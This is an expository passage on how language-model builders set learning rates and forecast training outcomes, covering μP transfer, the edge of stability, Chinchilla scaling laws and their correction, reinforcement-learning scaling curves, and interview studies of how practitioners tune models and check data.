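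*Tensor Programs V* also raised the question, still partly open, of why the best learning rate stops changing at a much smaller width than the loss does. Transfer is useful only because of this gap, since there would be no reason to train the large network if the small one were already as good. The theory describes what happens at infinite width and doesn't explain the gap. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that a few statistics of the network settle quickly as width grows and largely determine the best settings. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) gave the first proof that the best learning rate approaches a fixed value above zero as width grows, but only for networks without activation functions.

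Model builders benefited from μP years before anyone tested the reasons for it, as they had with batch normalisation. Unlike batch normalisation, μP came from a calculation, which gave the correct main exponent even though several of its assumptions fail in practice.

### Formulas fitted to small runs

Builders can also work without theory by finding the best learning rate for several small models and fitting a curve to the results. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) did this with mixture-of-experts models of 0.55 to 3 billion parameters. In its formula, doubling the number of parameters lowers the best learning rate by about 14 per cent, and doubling the training data lowers it by about 22 per cent.

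They then trained models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens (short pieces of text), once with the fitted formula and once with μP settings taken from a 2-billion-parameter model. The fitted formula gave better results at both sizes. After some further training on high-quality data, the 4-billion model scored 43.5 per cent on a broad test of knowledge with the fitted formula and 42.2 per cent with μP. The μP runs also relied on borrowed corrections for training length and weight decay, and a fault in any of them would also have worsened the μP results, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the width rule.

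Zhou and colleagues attribute the result to a normalisation step that many recent models apply inside attention. Theorists had warned that under standard rules some quantities inside a wide transformer grow out of control, but the team saw this growth only when they left the step out. Models that include it therefore already avoid much of the problem that μP solves.

Fitted formulas can also fail, because a curve may bend beyond the points it was fitted to. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, tested the usual assumption that the best learning rate follows a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. They trained models with 22 to 707 million parameters on up to 100 billion tokens. For the larger models and longer runs, the best learning rate was higher than the line predicted. In one test, they predicted the learning rate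 for the largest model from smaller ones, using about a fifth of the computation of a search at full size. The predicted rate was too low, and the large run would have needed 7.9 per cent more computation to make up for it.

Yang and colleagues still had to fit a curve, but they reduced this error by using theory to identify which quantity governs training. In these models, as with batch normalisation, only the direction of many weight vectors affects the output, so they measured how far the direction turns at each step and fitted their line to that instead of to the learning rate. The extra cost fell from 7.9 to 2.2 per cent, and from 8.7 to 1.3 per cent when they extrapolated from shorter runs of the full-size model.

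### The edge of stability

All of these rules carry a good learning rate from one model to another without explaining what makes it good. Part of the explanation lies in how sharply the loss curves. In the one-weight network, the loss was $(2w - 6)^2$, and its slope changes by 8 when $w$ changes by 1. That number is its curvature, and training diverged above a learning rate of 0.25, which is 2 divided by 8. The same holds for any loss shaped like a parabola. If the curvature is $\lambda$ and a weight is at distance $z$ from the minimum, the slope is $\lambda z$, so one step of gradient descent gives

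$$z_{\text{new}} = z - \eta \lambda z = (1 - \eta\lambda)\, z$$

The distance to the minimum shrinks only if $1 - \eta\lambda$ lies between −1 and 1, so the curvature must stay below $2/\eta$. With a learning rate of 0.02, the limit is 100. At a curvature of 99, each step multiplies the distance by −0.98, so the weight slowly converges while jumping from one side of the minimum to the other. At 101, the factor is −1.02 and the jumps grow.

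The sharpness of a network's loss is its largest curvature in any direction. In 2021 Cohen and colleagues tracked it while training several kinds of image network, using the whole dataset for every step. At every learning rate $\eta$ they tried, the sharpness rose to about $2/\eta$, then stayed there or slightly above. It would therefore level off near 100 at a learning rate of 0.02 and near 200 at 0.01.

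On a parabola, training above the limit would fail. A network escapes because its curvature varies from place to place, as Damian and colleagues worked out in 2022. Two weights are enough to show how. Suppose the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(100 + y)\,x^2$$

The curvature in the $x$ direction is $100 + y$. With a learning rate of 0.02 and $y = 2$, the curvature is 102, above the limit of 100, so $x$ jumps back and forth by growing amounts. The slope in the $y$ direction is $x^2/2$, so gradient descent always lowers $y$, and with it the curvature. This effect is negligible while $x$ is tiny, but $y$ falls faster as the jumps grow. By the time $x$ is nearly 3, the curvature has dropped below 100, and $x$ starts to shrink again. In real networks, further training tends to push the sharpness back up, and the two effects hold it near the limit.

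The 2025 account by Cohen and colleagues, which averages out the hops, turns this into a prediction of the whole path. When the network bounces in only one direction, the averaged weights $w$ follow

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\nabla \mathcal{L}(w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\, \nabla S(w)$$

Here $t$ is training time, $S$ is the sharpness, $\sigma^2$ is the average squared size of the hops and $\nabla$ is the gradient. The first term is ordinary descent on the loss. The second pushes the weights towards flatter regions, as $x$ did to $y$ in the example. The value of $\sigma^2$ must keep the sharpness at $2/\eta$, so nobody has to fit it to data. Simon and colleagues, including Cohen, report a close match with real networks when every step uses the whole dataset.

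The learning rate therefore affects both how fast the weights move and which solutions training reaches, because it sets a ceiling on sharpness. Builders still can't calculate the best learning rate from this, because theorists have no quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises in realistic networks and don't know when a flatter solution will do better on new examples.

### Adam, Muon and fair comparisons

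Theory is even weaker on the choice of optimiser. Adam adjusts the step for each weight separately. Muon, introduced in 2024, treats a layer's weights as a matrix and evens out the update so that a few strong directions don't dominate it. Nobody has explained why both beat plain gradient descent on large language models. Simon and colleagues would like principles for predicting when an optimiser will fail and for designing new ones. Kosson and colleagues suggest that Muon's updates may align with a layer's inputs to the same modest degree throughout training. This would explain why Muon seems to need less warm-up, but they didn't test it.

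Without such principles, builders have to compare optimisers by experiment, and the results depend heavily on the learning rate. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested claims that newer optimisers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual version of Adam. They tuned ten optimisers with equal care on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The fastest, including Muon, were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only about 1.1 times on the largest.

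Poor tuning of AdamW explained much of the difference from earlier claims. On a small model, Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in a commonly copied recipe could make AdamW up to twice as fast, matching the largest speedup claimed for its rivals. They also found that the ranking of two optimisers could reverse late in training, when the learning rate falls, so stopping a comparison early might have led to the wrong choice. Reliable rules for setting the learning rate would make these comparisons fairer and reduce the computing they need, even if nobody could explain why one optimiser did better.

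### What published training reports use

Several organisations have used μP or close variants in language models with published recipes. Kosson and colleagues cite reports from 2023 to 2025 on Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM, Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A. The evidence on commercial models is more indirect. Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest μP, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites the paper that introduced the transfer method, which OpenAI staff co-wrote. These sources don't show how many trials the companies still ran.

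For its first large language model, described in early 2024, DeepSeek instead ran small experiments and fitted a formula for the best learning rate based on the total amount of computation. In that formula, ten times as much computation lowers the learning rate by about a quarter. Two years later, Zhou and colleagues took the same approach with a formula that treats model size and data separately.

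Some teams combine a calculated setting with a searched one. *Block-Based Double Decoders* (2026) proposes a new language-model architecture. The researchers searched for the best learning rate on a model with a width of 64 and half a million parameters. For wider models, they multiplied the hidden layers' learning rate by 64 and divided it by the new width. They then checked with two random seeds whether the best value stayed the same, and it did for all three architectures they were comparing. They had no such rule for weight decay, so they tuned it separately for each architecture by trying a range of values.

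## Forecasting a large training run from small ones

A team that has a good learning rate still has to decide how large a model to train and on how much text. Builders of language models usually decide this with a scaling law, a formula fitted to the losses of many small runs and then used to predict the loss of a larger one. If these predictions keep proving accurate, builders pass the first test of declining opacity, which is predicting outcomes before the run.

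### Fitting the curve

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss falls along a power law as the model grows, so each doubling in size removes about the same fraction of the loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, combined one such curve for the size of the model with another for the amount of data:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

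Here $L$ is the loss at the end of pretraining, $N$ is the number of parameters (the numbers the network learns) and $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the preceding text doesn't fully determine the next token. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. $A$ and $B$ set the scale of these two terms, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

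To find the five constants, Hoffmann and colleagues used over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. A program searched for the values that brought the formula closest to the observed losses, giving less weight to runs that lay far off the curve. It returned $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $\alpha = 0.34$, $B = 410.7$ and $\beta = 0.28$. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

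$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7 \times 10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

A loss of 1.94 corresponds to giving the correct next token a typical probability of about 14 per cent. Doubling the model's size would lower the second term from 0.083 to 0.066, and doubling the training text would lower the third from 0.163 to 0.134.

These are the dimensions of Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained to test these results. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, using about as much computation as Chinchilla. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, of which 0.25 comes from the shortage of text. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters as Gopher but outperformed it on a wide range of tasks.

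Kaplan's team had given very different advice from the same kind of experiment. With ten times the computation, they would have made the model 5.5 times as large and used 1.8 times as much text, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues would increase both about 3.2 times. One reason for the difference was that Kaplan's team lowered the learning rate on the same schedule for every model, which made short training look less effective than it is. Most of their models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's. Several companies followed the 2020 advice and made the expensive mistake of training large models on too little text.

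### A corrected fit

Two years after Chinchilla, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) disputed the constants in its formula in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original data, so they recovered data on 240 runs from a published chart, reading each model's size and computation from a dot's position and its loss from the dot's colour. The published formula fitted these points badly.

They found two causes, both unrelated to neural networks. The fitting program had averaged its errors instead of adding them up, which made it stop before it reached the best fit, as one of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed. The published constants were also rounded. Writing $\beta$ as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 raises the third term by about 13 per cent for a typical dataset. The early stop also explained why Hoffmann and colleagues had reported such a narrow range for the exponent for the best model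 size, between 0.454 and 0.455. That precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

The table compares the two sets of constants and what they predict for two models, one the size of Chinchilla and one much larger.

| | Published in 2022 | Corrected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| $A$, $\alpha$ | 406.4, 0.34 | 482.0, 0.348 |
| $B$, $\beta$ | 410.7, 0.28 | 2,085.4, 0.366 |
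| Loss with 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss with 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.80 | 1.88 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter, at about Chinchilla's scale | about 70 | about 20 |

The correction did not change the practical advice. Hoffmann and colleagues had also estimated the best model size in two other ways, and trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter. The corrected formula agrees with that choice, unlike the published one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice still holds when the method is perturbed. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the data from the chart again and confirmed the advice and the finding of excessive precision.

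The forecasts for larger models did change. With the old constants, the trillion-parameter model should reach a loss of 1.80, which is below the corrected value of $E$. If the corrected constants are right, no model could reach that loss on the same text. The two formulas differ by only 0.03 for a model of Chinchilla's size, so a team could have used the wrong one for years without noticing.

### How far a curve can reach

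A formula can describe past runs well and still forecast badly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to part of Hoffmann's data and tested it on runs that used more computation. The predictions got worse as the gap in computation grew. Hoffmann and colleagues had already noticed a slight bend in their results, which made projections from their smallest models differ from those from larger ones.

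Long forecasts can succeed, however. A 2026 model card, Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, describes a forecast for a run with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens. The group registered the forecast before the run, so they could not have adjusted it afterwards. The forecast used 300 times less computation than the run, and the final loss was within 0.2 per cent of the prediction. Most of the loss cannot be reduced, so the error is larger than it sounds. For Chinchilla, with the corrected constants, it would be about 2.5 per cent of the reducible part, but an error of that size still makes for a good forecast.

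The Marin group had fixed its recipe for every size of model, including rules for the learning rate similar to those used to transfer settings from small models to large ones. Poor settings can hide a scaling law altogether. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the curves on models of up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 random combinations of hyperparameters at each size, they could see no law. With 64 combinations the law was clear but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256.

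Small models need this much tuning because few settings work well for them. In these experiments, 7.9 per cent of combinations of settings came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. A team that tries 4 combinations at each size therefore has about a 28 per cent chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73 per cent chance for the larger one. Its small models will often look worse than they are, by an amount that depends on luck, so a curve fitted to their results is unreliable.

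Forecasts from small models can be uncertain even when those models are well tuned. When Lourie and colleagues fitted several curves to separate samples of 128 runs at each size, the curves agreed closely near the data and diverged further from it. They differed mainly in their estimates of $E$, which is hard to estimate from small models because their losses are still far above it.

The same paper shows how this affects a real decision. Designers of transformers long disagreed about whether to normalise before or after each layer's computation. Lourie and colleagues compared the two designs using models of up to 134 million parameters. If each design had its own value of $E$, normalising afterwards would overtake normalising first at sizes beyond those they had trained, but if both shared one value, normalising first would stay ahead. They could not tell from the data which assumption was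 right. They chose normalising first, as most builders do today, because it was easier to tune and did better where the curves were most reliable. By their account, a theoretical analysis from 2020 had settled the original dispute by showing that normalising first improves the gradients at the start of training.

### From loss to abilities

People use models to write programs or answer questions, and a forecast of the loss is little help in predicting how well a model will do either. Researchers call tests of such abilities downstream tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 such tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. They checked whether scores improved steadily enough as the loss fell for a builder to extend the trend to a larger model. Scores did so on 18 tasks, or 39 per cent. On the others, scores got worse,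 rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend.

Part of the difficulty is that a loss depends on the text used to measure it. Lourie and colleagues compared the scores of models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, on a conversational question-answering test. For a given loss, RedPajama appeared to be the better training data when they measured the loss on C4, but C4 appeared better when they measured it on computer code. Details of the test matter too. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which used a different model design and number of answer choices.

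The 39 per cent figure comes from a single set of models and tasks, and Lourie and colleagues say that better techniques may improve on it. Some apparent failures result from the way answers are scored. Suppose a model chooses between four answers, and the strongest wrong one has a probability of 0.28. If successively larger models give probabilities of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 to the right answer, they improve steadily, but their scores on that question are 0, 0 and 1. The Marin group therefore forecasts in two steps, first predicting such probabilities from the amount of training computation and then converting them into scores.

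Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, challenge the view that scores are unpredictable. They report that a simple power law relates the logarithm of accuracy directly to the training budget if the number of tokens per parameter stays fixed. This is compatible with the irregular results of Lourie and colleagues, who also expect predictable trends under some conditions. But so far, builders need further experiments to find out which tasks and conditions those are.

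### Choosing data with small models

Builders often need to know only which of two options is better, which should be easier to predict than a score. The most thorough test of such predictions concerns the choice of training data, where theory helps least. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 corpora, or collections of text. Some corpora came from different sources, while others were variants of one collection, for example without its code or with only the best tenth of its documents. The researchers trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each corpus and used three random seeds for each size, making 1,050 models in all.

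Magnusson and colleagues trained their largest model size, a billion parameters, on every corpus, so they could check what would have happened if a team had chosen a different one. Most published comparisons lack this check because a company trains one large model on the data it picked and never learns how the rejected data would have done. For each pair of corpora, they tested whether a smaller model's results correctly predicted which corpus was better for the billion-parameter model, judged by its average score on ten multiple-choice tests.

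In a comparison of 25 corpora, results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two corpora would produce the better large model about 80 per cent of the time. That is about 240 of the 300 possible pairs, compared with 150 expected from a coin toss. Because every model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter, the small run used about 2 per cent as much compute as the large one.

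Magnusson and colleagues then tried eight ways of predicting the large model's score by fitting scaling laws to several small models. For the same amount of computation, none led to better choices than ranking models of a single size. This is surprising because, unlike a ranking, a fitted curve can predict that a corpus which starts behind will overtake another. The trends did often cross, although the team had trouble telling real crossings from noise. (For some corpora, rerunning even the largest model with another seed changed scores on most tests by around 2 percentage points.) Fitting and extending a curve for each corpus probably added more error than ignoring the crossings did. The team had also set the hyperparameters by formula instead of tuning each small model, which may have put the curves at a disadvantage.

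The tests behind this average differed widely. Small models gave useful guidance on easy science questions with 100,000 times less computation than some other tests required. On one reading test, almost no run smaller than the full one was informative. The researchers also tried comparing the probabilities that models gave to the right answers, instead of counting correct answers. With this change, small models using 0.01 per cent of the full computation predicted the better corpus over 80 per cent of the time on five tests, including two of programming. The change did not help with two mathematics tests.

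Lourie and colleagues conclude in their 2026 paper that small experiments can guide changes to a model but are of limited use for changes to its data. Models trained on the same data to the same loss have similar abilities, so a builder can compare them by loss, but this no longer holds when the data changes. The results of Magnusson and colleagues are somewhat more encouraging, because they compared abilities directly. But they do not show how often a builder testing billion-parameter models would pick the right data for a model a hundred times larger. In their 80 per cent figure, choosing wrongly between two nearly equal corpora also counts the same as choosing a much worse one.

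### Forecasts for reinforcement learning

In late 2025, post-training by reward had no established scaling law. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed one after spending more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour. They trained models to solve mathematics problems and measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that were correct, on 1,000 problems they had held back. Since a pass rate cannot exceed 1, they used an S-shaped curve:

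$$R = R_0 + (R_{\max} - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{k}}$$

$R$ is the pass rate after an amount of computation $C$, $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, and $R_{\max}$ is the ceiling that $R$ approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $k$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

Under this formula, a method that leads early can fall behind later. Suppose two methods start at a pass rate of 0.2 and have $k = 1$. The first has a ceiling of 0.5 and makes half its gain by 2,000 GPU-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 0.6 but takes 8,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain. After 2,000 GPU-hours, the first leads by 0.35 to 0.28. They are level at 16,000, and by 32,000 the second leads by 0.52 to 0.48. A team that chose between them at 2,000 GPU-hours would have picked the method that does worse in a long run. Khatri and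 colleagues found such reversals among real methods, along with many design choices that changed how fast the pass rate rose but hardly affected the ceiling.

In their main test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model and predicted the next 50,000. The results followed the prediction closely. This forecast was more modest than the Marin group's, since it only doubled the computation and continued the same run. The forecast also depended on a stable recipe. Some design choices in their initial experiments became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours, and the later tests of individual components took 16,000 GPU-hours each, enough to occupy 100 GPUs for nearly a week.

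Shorter runs may not reveal the ceiling. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that the curve flattens only after very long training, and that most runs within its budgets stopped before then. The paper therefore fits a straight line against the logarithm of computation, which describes the early part of the curve but cannot be used to predict the ceiling. It also found that models with a lower pretraining loss did better after reinforcement learning, and that pretraining loss was more closely related to performance after reinforcement learning than before it. This is useful to builders who would otherwise wait weeks to learn whether a change in pretraining had helped.

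Reinforcement learning outside language models shows similar patterns. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws in the amount of computation. It also describes a 2023 study that found that average reward was too uneven to extrapolate. The researchers instead used the least computation needed to reach a given level of performance, which gave smoother curves to forecast from.

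### Explaining the exponents

A builder can use these curves to predict what will probably happen, but not to explain why. A theory would derive the exponents from the data and the network without training the models first, and existing theories have done so mostly for simplified cases. Hoffmann and colleagues cite mathematical results for simpler settings that suggest an exponent of about one half for both terms, but their fitted values were 0.34 and 0.28. Doubling the text removes only 18 per cent of the third term with an exponent of 0.28, compared with 29 per cent if the exponent were one half.

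Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, present what they call the first theory to predict such an exponent for modern language models trained on real text. It covers the case in which the amount of data is the bottleneck, and it starts from how far back a model can usefully look. Words far apart in a text are only weakly related. If the strength of the relation falls as $n^{-\delta}$ for words $n$ tokens apart, a model can learn from it only when it is stronger than the random noise in the training data. In a dataset of $P$ tokens, that noise is about $1/\sqrt{P}$. Setting the two equal gives the longest useful distance:

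$$n^{-\delta} = P^{-1/2} \quad \Rightarrow \quad n^{*} = P^{1/(2\delta)}$$

Looking further back also makes the next word easier to predict. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that the remaining avoidable uncertainty falls as $n^{-\gamma}$. Putting $n^{*}$ into this expression gives

$$L - E \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\delta)}$$

If $\delta$ is 1, a hundred times more text reduces the noise tenfold and lets the model use words ten times further back. Cagnetta and colleagues measured $\gamma$ as about 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, so in this example the avoidable loss would fall by just over half. They tested the theory on TinyStories and a collection of Wikipedia articles, using the measured values of both exponents. The predicted slopes closely matched how the losses of several kinds of transformer fell.

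This is a start on the missing theory of data, because it connects a property of text to the outcome of training. But measuring $\gamma$ still requires a trained network, since most long sequences of words are too rare to count. The value was nearly the same for three architectures, which suggests that it is a property of the text. The derivation also assumes that the network quickly learns everything within the distance it can use, which Cagnetta and colleagues expect to be false for shallow networks. It gives only the slope of one curve, not the constants, the effect of the model's size, or the best way to divide a budget between parameters and text.

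A good fit doesn't show what causes the curve, either. Cagnetta and colleagues list several other proposed explanations. In one, networks learn many separate pieces of knowledge, from the most common to the rarest, and the loss follows a power law because the frequencies of those pieces do. But other researchers have found power-law scaling in artificial data without this pattern. If a team changes its data, the curve may change in different ways depending on which mechanism is at work.

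### When the recipe changes

For many engineering decisions, a reliable forecast may be enough. Engineers choose pipes using measured friction values, although physicists have no complete theory of turbulent flow. A team that can predict its final loss to within 0.2 per cent can decide whether a large run is worth the money, and can stop a run that falls behind the prediction. Lourie and colleagues also use scaling laws to catch mistakes. If a law fails to appear in the small runs, they suspect the hyperparameters, the model or the code, although they cannot tell from the missing law alone which one is at fault.

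But model builders know much less than pipe engineers about which measurements they can reuse when the design changes. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted the Chinchilla formula to language models that learn to fill in missing text instead of predicting the next word. The exponents for the best model size and amount of data were similar to Chinchilla's, but the best design used 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data and a correspondingly smaller model. Reusing Chinchilla's fit would have given roughly the right growth rates, but too large a model trained on too little data.

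A seemingly minor change to a training recipe can matter a great deal. In reinforcement learning for language models, one program generates the answers and another updates the weights, and the two can compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. The developers of MiniMax-M1 had reduced this mismatch by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. When Khatri and colleagues adopted the fix, the estimated ceiling on the pass rate rose from 0.52 to 0.61. A curve fitted to the earlier recipe could have predicted the 0.52 ceiling perfectly without revealing that the arithmetic was limiting it.

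*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a blog post by a researcher who trains models, describes much of the field's knowledge of scaling as tacit, understood by practitioners but often not well explained by theory. That can be enough while a recipe stays the same. After a change, the team usually has to fit the curve again, which can take hundreds of small-model runs. A theory like the one by Cagnetta and colleagues could eventually save some of that work by predicting how the slope changes with the training text, but the team would still have to train models to find where the new curve lies.

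## How practitioners build models

Theorists can calculate how a learning rate should change with width, and builders can fit curves that forecast the loss of a large run, but that doesn't show that most practitioners use these methods. Evidence about what they do comes from interviews, surveys, and the logs and reports that some teams have published about their training runs.

### Why people tune by hand

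Practitioners have four common methods for choosing hyperparameters. In manual tuning, the practitioner looks at the last result and decides what to try next. Grid search runs every combination of a few values, so three values for each of four settings take 81 runs. Random search draws combinations at random, and often beats a grid because some settings hardly matter. If only one of two settings affects the result, a three-by-three grid tests three values of it in nine runs, while nine random runs test nine. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far, uses it to pick the next trial, and usually needs the fewest runs.

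Many practitioners don't use the most efficient method to set hyperparameters. In *Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*, Bouthillier and Varoquaux (2020) asked researchers who had published at two leading conferences how they set hyperparameters, how many rival methods they compared and how they used random seeds. In *Practitioner Motives to Select Hyperparameter Optimization Methods*, Hasebrook, Morsbach and colleagues (2022) cite that survey for the claim that practitioners mostly tune by hand or use grid search, and investigate why.

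Researchers interviewed 20 people, 14 in academia and 6 in industry, for about half an hour each. They then ran an online survey for seven months, in which 71 people answered the questions about methods and goals and 31 finished the whole questionnaire. Among the 71, manual tuning was the most widely used method, followed by Bayesian optimisation. About 15 per cent had used only one method, so most of those who tune by hand know an alternative.

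Some of their reasons had nothing to do with understanding. Two academics used grid search because reviewers in their field would have expected them to explain Bayesian optimisation if they had used it. Another tuned by hand to avoid arguing with colleagues over shared computers. Others used whatever software was already installed. One interviewee said he would turn down a highly optimised search program if it lacked a convenient online dashboard.

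But many people also tuned by hand to learn about their models. About 69 per cent of the survey participants had pursued what Hasebrook and colleagues call model comprehension, the ability to predict how changing a hyperparameter will affect a model's behaviour. This is close to the first test of declining opacity, predicting outcomes before the run. Interviewees said they formed a guess about a setting, changed it, and saw at once whether they were right. A program that returns only the best combination doesn't give them this practice. One interviewee whose team had altered a standard architecture kept tuning manually because nobody knew what problems to expect.

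About 70 per cent of respondents felt they had come to understand their models better, and they rated manual tuning as especially helpful for this, but nobody checked whether they could make correct predictions. Interviewees who thought they understood their models expected to need less computation than a search program would. Survey participants who had tuned by hand to save computation generally reported that it had not worked, which is a reason to doubt that confidence. Hasebrook and colleagues know of no hard evidence that manual tuning beats the more advanced methods, though they note that its efficiency is hard to measure because people can't fully explain how they choose the next trial.

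One interviewee complained that people can often deduce how hyperparameters depend on each other, but search programs usually have no way to use this knowledge. The width rule for learning rates is one such dependence. Hasebrook and colleagues recommend tools that let people enter what they know before the search begins. The search would then use some theory but still rely mostly on trial and error.

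These findings mostly concern small models. Six of the 20 interviewees worked on images and only three on language, and over half of the people who finished the survey worked with tables of data. Someone whose model trains in ten minutes can develop a feel for the learning rate in an afternoon, but someone whose runs each take two months can learn this way only on smaller models.

### Which faults are hard to trace

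Learning from a bad result also requires finding out what went wrong. For *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) read 1,059 discussions and code changes from the programming websites Stack Overflow and GitHub, and found 149 that concerned faults specific to deep learning. Interviews with ten researchers and ten practitioners supplied 226 more examples. They sorted all of these into 92 types, then asked another 21 people which groups of faults they had encountered and how hard each was to identify and fix.

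| Group of faults | Had met it | Of those, called the effort high | Of those, called it critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data (too little, wrong labels, unbalanced) | 95% | 78% | 61% |
| Hyperparameters | 86% | 44% | 11% |
| Preparation of the data before training | 86% | 33% | 28% |
| Training process (memory, missing data variations) | 68% | 54% | 46% |
| Arrays of numbers with the wrong shape | 67% | 0% | 21% |

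With so few respondents, a difference of 10 percentage points may amount to only two people. But the contrast between the first row and the last is large, because some mistakes stop the program and others don't. Multiplying two arrays whose shapes don't match usually stops the program with an error that identifies the line. Training a network on wrong labels runs normally but produces a worse network. One interviewee had loaded images with their colour channels in the wrong position. The program ran anyway, and he still didn't understand how.

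People also found good designs by accident. One interviewee's team had assumed that its network needed at least four layers in each half, but ended up with a network half as deep that worked better. Another interviewee found that changing the learning rate by a factor of 10 or 100 altered accuracy by as much as 10 to 15 per cent. Humbatova and colleagues classify such cases as faults because a better choice existed, even though nobody could have spotted a mistake in advance.

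The study doesn't show how often builders fail to find the cause of a fault, because Humbatova and colleagues used only Stack Overflow questions that had an accepted answer and set aside cases whose cause they couldn't trace. They also found that training problems came up about four times as often in the interviews as in the online material, perhaps because strangers online can rarely diagnose them. Faults that people never explain are therefore likely to be missing from the records that are easiest to collect.

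### Judging data by eye

*Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development* (Qian, Reif and Kahng, 2024) is based on 30-minute interviews with ten people at Google who prepare data for language models. All ten named data quality as a challenge, but they had no agreed definition of it. One said that others dispute what one person considers very high quality, and that there is no objective standard.

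All of them checked data by looking at it in a spreadsheet. One read the first ten examples and perhaps some from the middle. Seven also wrote their own analysis programs, but the only tools they all had in common were spreadsheets and programming notebooks. Reading ten examples is a weak check. If one document in 20 is faulty, someone who reads ten at random has about a 40 per cent chance of seeing a faulty one. If one in 100 is faulty, the chance is under 10 per cent.

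The division of labour made problems easier to miss. A practitioner who worked on refining models said that his team assumed the data team had fixed everything, and looked at the data only if the trained model seemed wrong. Another said that various teams contributed pieces of a dataset that nobody really reviewed. So a builder might discover a fault in the data only if it made the trained model behave oddly, and would then have to work backwards from that behaviour to find the fault.

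Qian and colleagues report two explanations for this. Tool builders thought the field was too new for anyone to know which tools it needed. The interviewees also had no agreed goals or measures, and nobody can design a good test for an undefined property. Because no theory of data lets practitioners calculate what a document will contribute to a model, they have to rely on whether it looks right to them, and several admitted that this probably led them to see what they expected.

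The ten participants all worked at Google, and they are too few to represent the company, let alone the industry. Several suspected that their colleagues used more sophisticated methods. None of these four studies covers 2025 or 2026, and none returned to the same people after a few years, so they can't show whether habits are changing. Records of individual training runs cover more recent models.

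### The OPT-175B logbook

In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large scale language models with OPT-175B* announced that the company was also publishing its development notes, including the full logbook. Lockwood reports in *OPT-175B* that the 114-page logbook documents the work of the on-call engineers who kept the model training between 5 November 2021 and 6 January 2022. He calculates from the speed of the processors that the run made progress only 52 to 59 per cent of the time.

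Hardware caused much of the trouble in training Meta's OPT. A summary of the technical paper, *OPT: Open Pre-trained Transformer Language Models*, reports that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones. These restarts are little evidence that model building is poorly understood, since a broken processor would interrupt any large computation.

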